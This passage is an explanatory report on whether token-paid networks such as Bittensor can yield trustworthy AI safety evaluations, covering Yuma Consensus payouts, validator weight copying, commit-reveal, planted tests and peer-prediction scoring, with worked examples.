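# Whether token-paid decentralized networks can produce trustworthy AI evaluations

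## How a token-paid network scores AI systems

A safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI system has dangerous abilities or behaves harmfully, with a reported result. AI developers run many of these tests themselves. They also hire outside firms, cooperate with government institutes and use benchmarks that academics publish. Token-paid networks are a newer source of evaluations. These are open networks whose software pays participants in the network's own cryptocurrency, some for doing a task and others for scoring how well they did it. Participants do not have to give their names. Bittensor is the largest such network for AI work, and a few of its markets now offer safety testing.

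Token-paid networks are attractive because of weaknesses in how AI systems are tested now. A developer that commissions an outside test usually chooses the tester, pays for the work and decides how much access to grant, so a tester that reports unwelcome findings may lose its next contract. Few organizations have the people and computing power to test a leading model thoroughly, and new models appear faster than those few can examine them. Public benchmarks are cheap to run, but a developer can train on the questions, or try many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. An open network could ease these problems. It pays testers in tokens, so the developer being tested is not their client. Anyone with the skill can join, and competing participants can keep producing new test items after the old ones leak. But because a formula sets their pay, anonymous participants may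 learn to satisfy the formula instead of evaluating models well.

### What makes an evaluation trustworthy

A trustworthy evaluation meets four conditions. First, the evaluator ran the test on the named model, with the stated prompts and settings, as many times as claimed. Second, the evaluator honestly reports what it observed. Third, the test measures what it is meant to measure. A multiple-choice quiz on virology, for example, tests what a model knows about viruses but gives much less evidence of whether it could guide a novice through laboratory work. Fourth, an identifiable party has to correct any wrong result and bears a loss for it.

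An evaluation can meet some of these conditions and fail others. An evaluator can faithfully run a worthless test and honestly report the result. An evaluator can also copy someone else's correct score and falsely claim to have run the test, so that readers count two independent confirmations when there is only one. Payment rules mainly affect whether evaluators do the work and report it honestly, and they do little to improve a badly designed test.

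### Bittensor's roles and payments

Bittensor runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and its main currency is TAO. Bittensor's *The network* explains that the AI work happens outside the ledger, in separate markets called subnets. The ledger records the participants, their scores and their pay.

Each subnet has an owner, who registers it and writes its incentive mechanism, which defines what participants should produce and how others should judge it. Miners do the task, and validators score their work. Delegators, or stakers, put their tokens behind a validator and receive part of its income after the validator takes a commission. On a safety-testing subnet, a miner might look for prompts that make a certain model misbehave, and a validator would then replay the prompts and score how serious the failures were. The owner decides what counts as misbehavior, so whether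 the test measures what it claims to depends largely on the owner.

Voting power depends on stake, the tokens that a participant and its delegators have locked up. Each subnet has its own token, alpha, which trades against TAO, and a validator's voting power on a subnet is its alpha stake plus 0.18 times its TAO stake. A subnet has room for 256 participants by default. At most 128 of them, those with the most stake, may submit scores, and the current payment rules in Bittensor's *Emissions* also require at least 1,000 tokens' worth of stake. Neither eligibility nor voting power depends on an examination, a license or a record of past accuracy.

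Newly created tokens fund participants' pay. Since issuance halved in December 2025, the chain has created half a TAO every 12 seconds, or about 3,600 a day. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) valued this daily issuance at roughly $1.2 million in March 2026. Maymin discloses co-owning a project on the network. The TAO goes into pools where people trade it for the subnets' own tokens, and participants receive their pay in those tokens about every 72 minutes by default.

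By default, a Bittensor subnet's new tokens go 41% to miners, 41% to validators and their delegators, and 18% to the subnet's owner. Most descriptions, including *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025), present this split as fixed. Since a release of October 2026 (*Network upgrades, in order*), however, an owner may change it once a week, as long as miners get at least 33%, validators at most 50% and the owner at most 33%. Part of the validators' portion also goes to people who have staked TAO with the network as a whole rather than in any one subnet. Finding out how well a subnet pays for evaluation therefore requires looking up that subnet.

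The network allows at most 128 subnets. Bittensor's *Subnet Deregistration* still gave that limit in August 2026, and a snapshot in Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) showed 126 live subnets in July. When the network is full, a new subnet replaces the one whose token has the lowest average price, excluding subnets less than four months old.

Token prices also determine how much each subnet receives. According to Bittensor's own snapshot, the July upgrade raised the share of new tokens going to the top eight subnets from 32.8% to 52.7%, and cut the share going to the 94 subnets below a demand threshold from 38.4% to 12.5%. A subnet could test AI systems carefully and still earn very little if traders didn't want its token. *State of Bittensor* (2026), by the crypto broker FalconX, reports that 67 of 128 subnets were withholding at least 99% of miners' pay in April 2026. Under the newer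 rules, a subnet that withholds miners' pay loses a matching part of its claim on new TAO.

### Yuma Consensus, with a worked example

Yuma Consensus is the rule that turns validators' scores into payments. Networks that sell storage or computing time can measure what they pay for and catch most cheating with direct checks. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* presents the rule as a solution to a harder case, where the value of the work is a matter of judgment and a group of validators could skew the scores without leaving obvious traces.

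In this example, three validators, A, B and C, hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and score two miners. Each validator submits a row of scores, which Bittensor calls weights, though they are unrelated to the parameters inside an AI model. The software rescales each row to add up to 1. A submits (0.7, 0.3), B submits (0.6, 0.4) and C submits (0.1, 0.9). A and B rate the first miner higher, while C rates the second much higher.

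Because of the rescaling, A's 0.7 is the first miner's share of A's total approval, not a measure of that miner alone. If both miners became twice as good, every row could stay the same. To publish an absolute finding, such as that a model resisted 95% of attacks, a subnet has to calculate it separately.

**The consensus score.** For each miner, the software looks for the highest score that enough of the stake supports. Write $S_i$ for validator $i$'s share of the stake and $W_{ij}$ for its score of miner $j$. The consensus score is

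$$m_j=\max\Big\{\,w:\ \sum_{i:\,W_{ij}\ge w} S_i\ \ge\ \kappa\Big\}$$

where $\kappa$ is about one half by default. This is a median in which each validator counts in proportion to its stake. For the first miner, only A supports a score as high as 0.7, and A has just 0.40 of the stake. A and B both support 0.6, and together they have 0.75, so the consensus is 0.6. For the second miner, C stands alone at 0.9 with 0.25 of the stake, while B and C together have 0.60 and both support 0.4. The consensus is (0.6, 0.4).

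**Clipping.** The software cuts every score above the consensus down to it and leaves lower scores alone:

$$\hat W_{ij}=\min(W_{ij},\,m_j)$$

A's row becomes (0.6, 0.3), B's stays at (0.6, 0.4) and C's becomes (0.1, 0.4).

**Miners' pay.** Each miner's rank is the sum of its clipped scores, with each validator's score counting by stake, and its pay is its portion of all the ranks:

$$R_j=\sum_i S_i\,\hat W_{ij},\qquad I_j=\frac{R_j}{\sum_k R_k}$$

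The first miner's rank is 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.475, and the second miner's is 0.36. The first therefore receives about 57% of the miners' tokens and the second about 43%.

Although C was outvoted, its low score for the first miner still counts in the sum. If C had agreed with B, the first miner would have received 62.5%. Clipping limits how far a minority can inflate a friend's pay. Bittensor correctly points out that a dishonest minority also cannot pull down the consensus score of a miner whom the majority rates highly, but the minority's low scores can still reduce that miner's pay somewhat.

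**Validator trust.** This is the part of a validator's row that survives clipping:

$$T_i=\sum_j \hat W_{ij}$$

Validator trust comes to 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.5 for C. The name can mislead, because validator trust measures agreement with the bulk of the stake. B would still score 1.0 if it had never looked at the miners' work.

**Bonds and dividends.** Validators earn through bonds, which work rather like shares in the miners. On default settings, a validator's new bond with a miner is its portion of the stake-weighted, clipped scores that the miner received:

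$$\Delta B_{ij}=\frac{S_i\,\hat W_{ij}}{\sum_k S_k\,\hat W_{kj}},\qquad B_{ij}^{(t)}=0.1\,\Delta B_{ij}+0.9\,B_{ij}^{(t-1)}$$

The second formula averages bonds over time. A validator that starts scoring a miner needs ten rounds, about half a day on the default schedule, to build up 65% of its eventual bond, so a validator that recognizes a good miner early has an advantage over latecomers. A validator's dividend, its share of the validators' tokens, is the sum of its bonds, each multiplied by the miner's pay:

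$$D_i=\sum_j B_{ij}\,I_j$$

If the scores stay constant until the averages settle, each validator's dividend is proportional to its stake multiplied by its validator trust. A receives 43%, B 42% and C 15%, and C earns half as much per staked token as B. Owners can switch on variants of the bond formula that would change these figures. Bittensor calls the penalty on validators like C slashing. On other networks that term means confiscating stake, but here C loses income and keeps all its stake.

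Now suppose that C was the only validator that ran the tests, and that the second miner did do better. Every number above would stay the same, because no term in the formulas represents the true quality of the miners' work. The September 2025 version of Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* says that validators are paid for evaluations that "predict the eventual convergence of other validators' evaluations". If most validators are careful and independent, predicting their evaluations may give much the same result as judging the work accurately, but the formulas don't measure whether validators are careful or independent.

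The outcome also depends on who holds the stake. For example, C could hold 55% of it, A 25% and B 20%, with all the scores unchanged.

| | C has 25% of the stake | C has 55% of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus score (miner 1, miner 2) | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Validator trust (A, B, C) | 0.9, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5, 1.0 |
| Miners' pay (miner 1, miner 2) | 57%, 43% | 13%, 87% |
| Validators' pay (A, B, C) | 43%, 42%, 15% | 13%, 13%, 73% |

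The consensus now matches C's scores exactly, so A and B look unreliable. C also collects 73% of validators' pay on 55% of the stake, so its majority grows if it stakes what it earns. Stake is for sale, and the payment rules don't stop the developer of a model under test from buying it. In the data that Lui and Sun collected up to early 2025, a very small group of wallets already held a majority of the stake in most subnets.

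Bittensor's guarantee covers networks in which honest validators hold most of the stake. It protects the honest side's share of stake and rewards against a coordinated minority, though this takes more than a bare majority. In simulations of networks with 512 participants, 64 of them validators, an honest side with 70% of the stake could keep its position if honest miners supplied more than 75% of the real value. The model behind the guarantee assumes that honest validators score correctly, so the simulations are not evidence that the scores are accurate.

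If a subnet has no valid scores, Bittensor still distributes tokens, in proportion to stake. If the miners earn nothing in a round, their tokens go to the validators. Bittensor also lists an upcoming option called Null Consensus, under which the scores of the single validator with the most stake would set miners' pay, and validators would earn in proportion to stake regardless of what they reported. Miners' pay in a subnet that adopted it would depend on one validator's honesty, though it would be clear whose scores were used.

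### Ways to collect the pay without the work

Validator laziness means collecting a validator's pay without doing the evaluation work. One form is weight copying, in which a validator submits scores taken or computed from other validators' published scores. Because Yuma Consensus rewards agreement, a copier can earn as much as the validators it copies. Opentensor, the organization that first developed Bittensor, had already observed validators earning rewards from others' work when it published *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper on possible remedies.

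In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many participants. Splitting a stake among ten names gains no votes under Yuma Consensus, because the median is weighted by tokens, but a miner with ten names may sell the same work ten times. In collusion, participants secretly coordinate their reports for gain, as when several validators agree to give high scores to miners they own.

### Questions with and without a checkable answer

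How much damage such behavior can do depends on whether there is a correct answer that people can later learn, called ground truth. Opentensor's working paper distinguishes two settings. In the verifiable setting, the truth about miners' performance comes out after some delay, as it does with a weather forecast. In the non-verifiable setting, which covers tasks such as generating an image or summarizing a text, it never comes out.

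Some safety evaluations can be checked immediately, and others only later. If a miner reports a prompt that makes a model give out forbidden instructions, anyone with access to the same version of the model can replay the prompt, preferably several times, since a model's answers vary from run to run. To check a claim that an AI system wrote code that breaks into a certain program, a validator can run the code on a test machine. Answers to a quiz with a sealed answer key can be checked the day the key comes out, and a forecast that users will defeat a model's safeguards within a month of release can be checked once the month is over.

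Other questions stay open no matter how long we wait. Evaluators can disagree in good faith over whether a borderline answer is harmful enough to count as a failure. Nobody can look up whether a model that behaved well in a test would also behave well when it had reason to think no one was watching. It is also hard to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, rather than having one that testers failed to bring out.

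One evaluation can contain both questions with checkable answers and questions without them, and the difference often depends on whether the evaluator reports a failure. A report of a failure can include the prompt that caused it, which others can run to check the claim. A report of no failures offers no such test, so an evaluator who never searched can submit the same report as one who searched for a week. If someone finds a failure later, it shows that the report was wrong, but not whether the evaluator was lazy or unlucky. Yet developers, and regulators deciding about a release, often most want to rely on a report of no failures.

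A network can pay evaluators for being right when ground truth becomes available. Otherwise, it can mainly pay them for agreeing with each other, which is the situation Yuma Consensus was built to handle. The formulas are the same in both cases, so a subnet owner who wants validators' scores checked against ground truth has to write those checks into the subnet's own scoring rules. Even then, the owner can lengthen the payment round from 72 minutes to at most about seven days, so if an answer takes months to emerge, validators are paid for their guesses long before anyone can check them.

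## Theory: why validators skip the work and copy scores

### The verifier's dilemma

Checking someone else's work costs money, and one more check changes little if enough other people already check it. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this problem the verifier's dilemma in a study of Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs. Ethereum's miners at that time were computers that raced to add the next block of transactions and earned fees for the transactions they added. They were also supposed to check others' blocks, but nobody paid them for it.

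*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes a miner's dilemma. Checking a demanding program puts the miner behind in the race to mine the next block, but skipping the check risks building on an invalid block, which the other miners will reject, and losing the reward. Roughly, checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error times the loss from missing it exceeds the cost of the check. That chance shrinks as other miners check more carefully, so the temptation to skip is greatest when the system seems to work well.

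In July 2015, chains that broke Bitcoin's rules survived longer because many miners had stopped checking blocks before building on them. Wilcox (2015), in *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue*, told other Bitcoin developers that miners have a reason not to check blocks if checking takes any time or resources.

The dilemma takes a different form in Bittensor, which does pay its validators but rewards them for agreeing with each other. A validator can skip the evaluation and still get paid if it can work out what the others will report.

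### Why copying pays

Opentensor's working paper, *Weight Copying in Bittensor*, models this as a game that validators play over many rounds. In each round, a validator decides whether to evaluate the miners, at a cost $c$. If it does, it observes a signal about each miner's performance. It then submits scores whether or not it looked. Its total payoff is

$$u_i=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\big(D_i^{(t)}-c\,a_i^{(t)}\big)$$

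where $D_i^{(t)}$ is its dividend in round $t$, $a_i^{(t)}$ is 1 if it evaluated and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ sets how much later income counts. An honest validator evaluates in every round and reports what it saw.

Opentensor then asks which scores earn a validator the most in a single round, assuming that one validator is too small to change the consensus or the miners' pay. Raising its score $w$ for a miner increases the validator's share of the bond with that miner, which is $S_iw/(S_iw+K)$, where $K$ is the sum of everyone else's stake-weighted scores. Clipping removes any part of $w$ above the consensus score, so going higher adds nothing and the validator's best report is the consensus itself. The proof changes one score at a time, whereas a validator's actual scores must add up to 1, but dividends also fall in Opentensor's simulations as a validator's scores move away from the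 consensus.

This argument does not depend on the validator's own signal. In the worked example of Yuma Consensus above, a newcomer with a tiny stake could submit (0.6, 0.4) without testing anything and receive a validator trust of 1.0. Validator A, which may have tested both miners thoroughly, received 0.9. The newcomer would earn about 11% more per staked token than A and save the cost of testing.

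Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* calls the optimized version of this strategy the stake-weighted averaging attack, although the attack uses a median. The copier waits until the other validators' scores are public, calculates the stake-weighted median for each miner and submits the result. Honest validators test different samples and make different mistakes, so each misses the median by a little, while the copier matches it. Many large copiers used this method, and Bittensor acknowledges that it gave them higher returns than any single honest validator. People who delegate stake look for high returns, so a successful copier can also attract more stake and more votes.

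Some validators copy scores because they can't get started any other way. *Weight Copying*, a guide from the Bittensor data site Taostats, explains that miners on some subnets ignore requests from validators with little stake, so a new validator can't evaluate them. By copying, it can show good returns, attract delegators and build up enough stake for miners to respond.

A network would struggle to detect and punish copiers because copying is hard to define. Opentensor considered treating one validator's scores as copied if they closely followed another's after a delay. Under that definition, two honest validators measuring the same miners could each appear to copy the other, and an honest validator with a slow connection would appear to copy habitually. Opentensor chose to make copying difficult instead of penalizing similar scores.

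### Commit-reveal, step by step

Its remedy is commit-reveal, in which validators submit their scores sealed and reveal them later. In the 2024 design, a validator combines its scores with a random number and runs them through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. The validator posts the fingerprint before one deadline, then the scores and the random number before a later one. The chain checks that they match the fingerprint. If they don't, or if the validator posts nothing, the chain keeps that validator's scores from the previous round.

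The fingerprint hides the scores and stops the validator from changing them, because the validator can't find different scores with the same fingerprint. Without the random number, identical scores would give identical fingerprints, and a copier with a list of old fingerprints could recognize repeated scores.

This design let a validator wait for others to open their scores and then decide whether opening its own would help or hurt its validator trust. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* describes the current version, which removes that choice. The validator's software encrypts its scores so that they will open at a set time. The key comes from Drand, a separate decentralized network that publishes a new random value at regular intervals. When Drand publishes the value for that time, the chain decrypts everyone's scores without further action from the validators and feeds them into Yuma Consensus.

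Bittensor's *commit_reveal_period* gives a default delay of one payment round (about 72 minutes) and a maximum of 100 rounds (about five days). According to Bittensor's *commit_reveal_weights_enabled*, the feature is on by default for new subnets, although the August 2026 guide still lists it as off. Proposals for other AI-evaluation networks, such as *TRUST* (2026) and *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), also have evaluators seal their verdicts.

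The delay makes miners wait longer to learn how they did, and a new miner may be removed before its scores count unless the owner extends the period in which newcomers are protected. Inference Labs' *Proof of Weights* (2024), a proposal from a company that develops cryptographic proofs as an alternative, adds that a dishonest validator can try to predict the hidden scores.

### What the proof assumes

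Opentensor's proof that copying loses under commit-reveal covers a narrow case in which all the other validators are honest and see the same signals. In each round, effectively a coin toss decides which of two score patterns they report. The copier knows only the previous round's pattern, so it is wrong half the time. If being wrong costs it $\varepsilon$ tokens in dividends, it loses $\varepsilon/2$ per round on average. Evaluating is then the better choice if it costs less than $\varepsilon/2$ per round.

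The result applies to a single round, and Opentensor lists the extension to repeated play as an open problem. The proof also has a gap. It requires that the highest possible dividend differ between the two patterns by more than $\varepsilon$. But a copier loses only if the best report for one pattern does badly against the other, which this condition doesn't guarantee. The argument works if one assumes the copier's loss directly.

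The coin toss matters most for safety evaluation. If scores change with probability $q$ in each round, the copier's average loss is $q\varepsilon$, and evaluating pays only if

$$c<q\,\varepsilon.$$

Suppose an evaluation costs 10 tokens and a validator loses 30 when it copies an outdated score. If scores change in half of all rounds, a copier loses 15 tokens per round on average, so it would do better to evaluate. If they change in one round out of ten, the average loss falls to 3 tokens, less than the 10 it saves by not evaluating, so copying is more profitable.

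### A replay of 30 subnets

Opentensor also tested commit-reveal on recorded data from about 46 hours in May 2024. To each of 30 subnets, it added an artificial validator with 5% of the stake that always submitted the latest consensus it could see. It then lengthened the reveal delay and compared the copier's dividend per staked token with the median validator's. A ratio of 1 means the copier earned as much per staked token as the median validator.

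| Shortest delay that pushed the copier below the median | Number of subnets |
|---|---|
| 1 round (72 minutes) | 5 |
| 3 to 5 rounds (3.6 to 6 hours) | 3 |
| 7 to 9 rounds (8.4 to 10.8 hours) | 6 |
| 11 to 13 rounds (13.2 to 15.6 hours) | 4 |
| 19 rounds (22.8 hours) | 2 |
| No delay in the simulation was enough | 10 |

A long enough delay thus worked in 20 subnets, but today's default of one round would have been enough in only five of them.

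Copying can still be worthwhile when the ratio of a copier's dividend rate to the honest rate falls below 1. The copier could instead delegate its stake to an honest validator, but validators at that time kept 18% of their delegators' dividends by default. Delegating would therefore earn it 82% of the honest rate, so copying remained worthwhile until the ratio fell to 0.82. The ratio didn't fall that far in any of the 30 subnets. In five of the subnets where the delay worked well, it settled at about 0.95.

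The ratio also leaves out the cost of evaluation. At a ratio of 0.95, an honest validator keeps more than a copier only if it spends less than 5% of its dividends on evaluating. A thorough safety test of a large model could easily cost more. Opentensor expects delegators to move their stake to validators with better returns, which could shrink the copiers' influence over time wherever the ratio is below 1. In the other ten subnets, delegators would have had reason to favor the copier.

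The replay's numbers are uncertain for two reasons. Real validators and miners would react to a new rule, and the recorded scores don't reflect that. Opentensor had also already seen validators copying, so the median validator in the data may have been a copier too.

Liu, Yu and Steeves (2024) called the scheme a success in a later poster on the same data, *Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor*. They found that a delay of up to 18 hours cut the copier's relative return by 0% to 11%, depending on the subnet. They described the consensus as "public and slow-moving", which helps explain why the cut was so small.

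### Later attempts to raise the penalty

Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) proposed widening the advantage that early bonds give over latecomers through "liquid alpha", which lets bonds with different miners grow at different speeds. Opentensor simulated a copier that lagged by five rounds. After a large jump in one miner's score, liquid alpha cut the copier's share of dividends at round five by about 25%, from 0.0071 to 0.0053. The copier was still reporting the old score at that point. After a small jump, the cut was 6%, and from the eighth round onward liquid alpha helped the copier.

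On eight real subnets, liquid alpha cut two to eight rounds from the delay needed to deter copying. Opentensor left out the subnets where neither remedy was enough. Liu and colleagues point out that if weaker miners don't improve, bonds end up at the same values with or without liquid alpha.

Bittensor has since revised the method. Bittensor's *liquid_alpha_enabled* explains that the speed now depends on how far a validator's score is from the consensus, but only if the owner also turns on a newer bond formula, Yuma3. According to Bittensor's *The V446 Upgrade* (2026), owners have also been able to measure that distance from either the current or the previous consensus since August 2026. The 2024 replay predates these changes, so a copier's returns may be different now.

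Bittensor's *Releases* lists an upcoming option called Null Consensus, which would pay validators by stake alone. This would end the reward for copying scores, but also the reward for evaluating.

### Safety scores that hardly change

Hiding scores deters copying only if the scores are out of date by the time they are revealed. An earlier version of Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* suggested longer delays for subnets whose miners rarely change rank. In its current guide to weight copying, from August 2026, Bittensor says "nothing can prevent weight copying" if rankings are too static. It advises subnet owners to design tasks that keep miners improving, and suggests liquid alpha for subnets whose scores change only about once a week.

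How much copying matters for safety testing depends on what the validators score. If they score testers by the new failures each one finds, the ranking can change every round, so an old ranking is a poor guide to the next. If they rate the AI models themselves, the scores hardly change, because a fixed version of a model that resists 95% of a fixed set of attacks today will resist about 95% of them next week. Once the first result is public, any validator can copy it without running a test.

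Copying a correct score gives a false impression of independent confirmation, and the score can become wrong when the model changes. Suppose a developer releases an update that weakens a model's safeguards, and validators with 60% of the stake keep copying the last consensus score. Validators with the other 40% run the tests and report a lower score. Because the copiers hold a majority, the consensus doesn't change, and they copy it again in the next round. The validators that found the problem lose income for disagreeing, which gives them a reason to start copying too.

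Fresh test items, an obvious remedy for copying, can make the problem worse. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of a large stock of prompts, and each validator tests it on 1,000 new prompts per round and reports the failure rate. A careful validator will typically miss the true rate by about 0.7 percentage points through chance alone. The median of many validators' reports will be much closer to 5%, and so will the average of past rounds. A copier that submits this average will therefore agree with the consensus more closely than the validators who ran the tests.

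Copying is less accurate if all validators test the same 1,000 new prompts, since their results will then share a chance deviation that the copier can't foresee. But the copier will typically still be only 0.7 points off. A subnet can do better by asking for a verdict on each prompt instead of an overall rate, because past rounds don't show which new prompts will cause failures. With a 5% failure rate, though, a validator that marks every prompt as harmless is right 95% of the time, so the scoring rule would have to reward finding failures much more than confirming safe answers.

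Validators who score a new model only once, under seal, have no earlier score of that model to copy. A lazy validator could still make a good guess from the previous version's score or the developer's published results. A network that tested each model only once would also miss later changes, so it would have to either repeat tests, which lets validators copy earlier scores, or leave old results unchecked.

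### Planted tests and forced errors

A planted test is an item with a known answer, secretly mixed in with ordinary items. A validator that isn't doing the work will sooner or later get one wrong. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* mentions the idea briefly and leaves it for future work. Opentensor notes that if a fraction $p$ of the items are planted, the penalty for failing one should be on the order of $1/p$.

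Suppose that an evaluation costs 10 tokens and 2% of the items are planted. A validator that skips an item saves 10 tokens and has a 2% chance of paying the penalty $F$. Skipping is unprofitable if $0.02F$ is more than 10, so the penalty must exceed 500 tokens. This assumes that a lazy validator always fails a planted test and a careful one never does. If a lazy guess passes with probability $g$ and a careful validator fails by mistake with probability $e$, the condition becomes

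$$F>\frac{c}{p\,(1-g-e)}.$$

If a lazy validator gets a yes-or-no question right half the time and a careful one gets it wrong 5% of the time, the penalty has to exceed about 1,100 tokens. If 95% of the planted items are harmless, a validator that always answers "harmless" passes 95% of the time, and the penalty would have to exceed 10,000 tokens even if careful validators never made mistakes. Planting mostly harmful items allows a much smaller penalty, provided that they don't stand out.

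A subnet also needs a way to collect a penalty this large. Yuma Consensus leaves stakes untouched, so the subnet would have to withhold future pay or require its own deposit. An honest validator could lose the earnings from dozens of evaluations over one mistake, which may deter small validators. Raising the share of planted items to 20% would lower the penalty from 500 tokens to 50, but the network would spend a fifth of its effort on questions that somebody has already answered.

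Truebit, a system for outsourcing computations from Ethereum, uses rewards for the same purpose. Teutsch and Reitwießner argue that paying people to check doesn't ensure that they look, and that a bounty for finding errors attracts nobody if errors are rare. Truebit therefore creates errors on purpose, in about one task in a thousand, and pays a jackpot to whoever reports one. If a check costs 10 tokens, the jackpot must be at least 10,000 tokens for checking to break even. They estimate that funding the jackpot with a margin of safety would require a tax on customers of 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation.

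To produce a forced error, the solver (the participant doing the computation) prepares a right and a wrong answer and posts hashes of both. A random number the solver chose earlier, combined with data from the next Ethereum block, determines which answer it must submit. The solver can't know which it will be when it posts the hashes, and the checkers can't know until after they have decided whether to object. If someone objects and the error turns out to be forced, the solver hands over the right answer and the customer loses nothing.

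To settle an objection about an unforced error, Truebit has the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, which Ethereum's miners can check with little computing power. A dispute over whether a chatbot's reply was harmful can't be reduced to a step that miners could check.

Jackpots also attract people who want the money without doing the checks. Truebit shrinks the total payout when many participants object to the same error, so that nobody gains by objecting under many names. Teutsch and Reitwießner realized that an attacker could exploit this by objecting a hundred times to a forced error, leaving honest checkers with almost nothing until they quit. The attacker could then submit a false result with nobody checking. To prevent this, they have checkers choose tasks at random, so the attacker can't predict which results someone will check.

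### Who writes the planted tests

Truebit doesn't need a trusted person to write its tests, because anyone can produce a wrong answer to a calculation, and the solver can prove afterward that it also had the right one. Random audits also avoid the need to write tests. In the training run that *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes, strangers' computers generated text, and validators could recheck a random sample up to 100 times faster than the computers had produced it. The strangers didn't know which pieces the validators would check. But the project still had to rely on its validators to do the rechecking.

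For safety evaluations, somebody has to know the answer to a planted item and keep it secret until the validators have reported. The subnet's owner could do this, but an owner who also runs a validator, or has friends who do, can pass on the answers. Opentensor includes subnet owners among the parties whose collusion planted tests are meant to catch. The model's developer could also keep the answers, but it has an interest in the result. An outside institute would be more credible, but the network would then depend on a trusted party.

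When a failure is easy to reproduce, the network can reduce this dependence. A participant finds a prompt that makes the model give out forbidden instructions, posts a fingerprint of the prompt and the evidence, and submits the prompt to the pool of test items, from which the software draws at random. After the validators report, the participant reveals what was fingerprinted, and anyone can replay the prompt. Outsiders could then catch a participant who lied about the answer, but not one who shared it with an accomplice. The network would also need a constant supply of new items, because each planted item loses its value when it becomes public. With 10,000 items a day and 2% planted, participants would have to find 200 new failures every day.

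A report that a model has no serious failures is harder to check with planted tests, because each test would have to be a whole model with a flaw that its makers know about and evaluators can find only by searching. Few organizations can build a convincing one, so the network would depend on those few to make the flaw realistic and keep it secret.

Validators can also pass planted tests without working independently. If ten of them share the results of one careful evaluation, all ten pass. Giving each validator different items prevents this, but it removes the overlap that lets others confirm a result.

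When a question calls for judgment, the writer can plant only cases whose answers are clear enough to defend, such as a reply with complete instructions for making a weapon. Validators who recognize these cases can judge them properly and guess at the borderline ones, where a careful opinion is most useful.

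## Theory: paying for honest judgment when no answer is known

Planted tests work only when someone already knows the answer. For other questions, economists and computer scientists have developed peer prediction, a family of rules that pay each evaluator based on how their report compares with other evaluators' reports. When two people examine the same thing, one person's findings help predict the other's. Peer prediction uses that link to make an honest report more profitable than a false one.

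### Scoring a report as a forecast

The name "peer prediction" comes from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; journal version 2005). In its main example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers of a good product have a good experience 85% of the time, and buyers of a bad one 45% of the time. A buyer who has a bad experience should still expect a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one. If a website paid her for matching the next buyer's report, she would do better to report a good experience.

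Miller and colleagues replace matching with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their highest expected pay when they state their true probabilities. One such rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. The buyer only reports "good" or "bad", and the software works out the forecast. A "bad" report implies a 54% chance that the next report is good, and a "good" report implies 71%. After a bad experience, the two reports have these expected scores:

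$$\text{“bad”: }\;0.54\ln 0.54+0.46\ln 0.46\approx-0.69$$

$$\text{“good”: }\;0.54\ln 0.71+0.46\ln 0.29\approx-0.75$$

The honest report scores higher. Adding a constant makes the payments positive, and multiplying them by a large enough number covers the cost of a careful evaluation.

Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy, but it is not the only equilibrium. If every buyer always reports "good", each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, whereas honest buyers average −0.63. This is also an equilibrium, but the reports reveal nothing about the product. The software also needs the probabilities in advance. For safety testing, someone would have to know how often models fail and how accurate validators are before anyone has run a test.

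Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) does not require this knowledge. Each person gives their own answer and forecasts how others will answer. The method rewards accurate forecasts and answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose all validators forecast that 5% of them will call a certain reply unsafe, and 20% do. Those who called it unsafe score ln(20/5), or about 1.4, and those who called it safe score ln(80/95), or about −0.2. A validator who finds the reply unsafe has some evidence that others will too, and so has reason to expect "unsafe" to be more common than the group forecast.

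Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium of Prelec's rule, but only if the number of answers to each question grows without limit. A later version of the rule works for small groups, but it gives blind agreement the highest possible reward. A Bittensor subnet has a limited number of validators, and having all of them test every item would be expensive.

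### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a rule for yes-or-no questions that needs only a few reports on each item. It pays two validators for agreeing on an item that both judged. It then subtracts the agreement that one would expect anyway, which it estimates from items that only one of them judged. In the simplest version, the payment is

$$\mathbb 1[r_1^{k}=r_2^{k}]-\mathbb 1[r_1^{\ell}=r_2^{m}]$$

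where $r_1^k$ is one validator's report on the shared item $k$, $r_2^k$ is the other's, and $\ell$ and $m$ are two different items. Each bracket counts as 1 if the reports match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose two validators independently judge outputs as safe or unsafe, each is right 80% of the time, and 10% of the outputs are unsafe. They agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If each earned one token whenever they agreed, honest validators would average 0.68 tokens per output. If both always said "safe", they would earn one token per output without evaluating anything.

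Honest validators call 26% of the outputs unsafe, 8% correctly and 18% by mistake. Their reports on two different outputs therefore match with probability 0.26² + 0.74², or 0.615. The multi-task rule pays them 0.68 − 0.615 = 0.065. Validators who always say "safe" also match on different outputs every time, so they receive 1 − 1 = 0.

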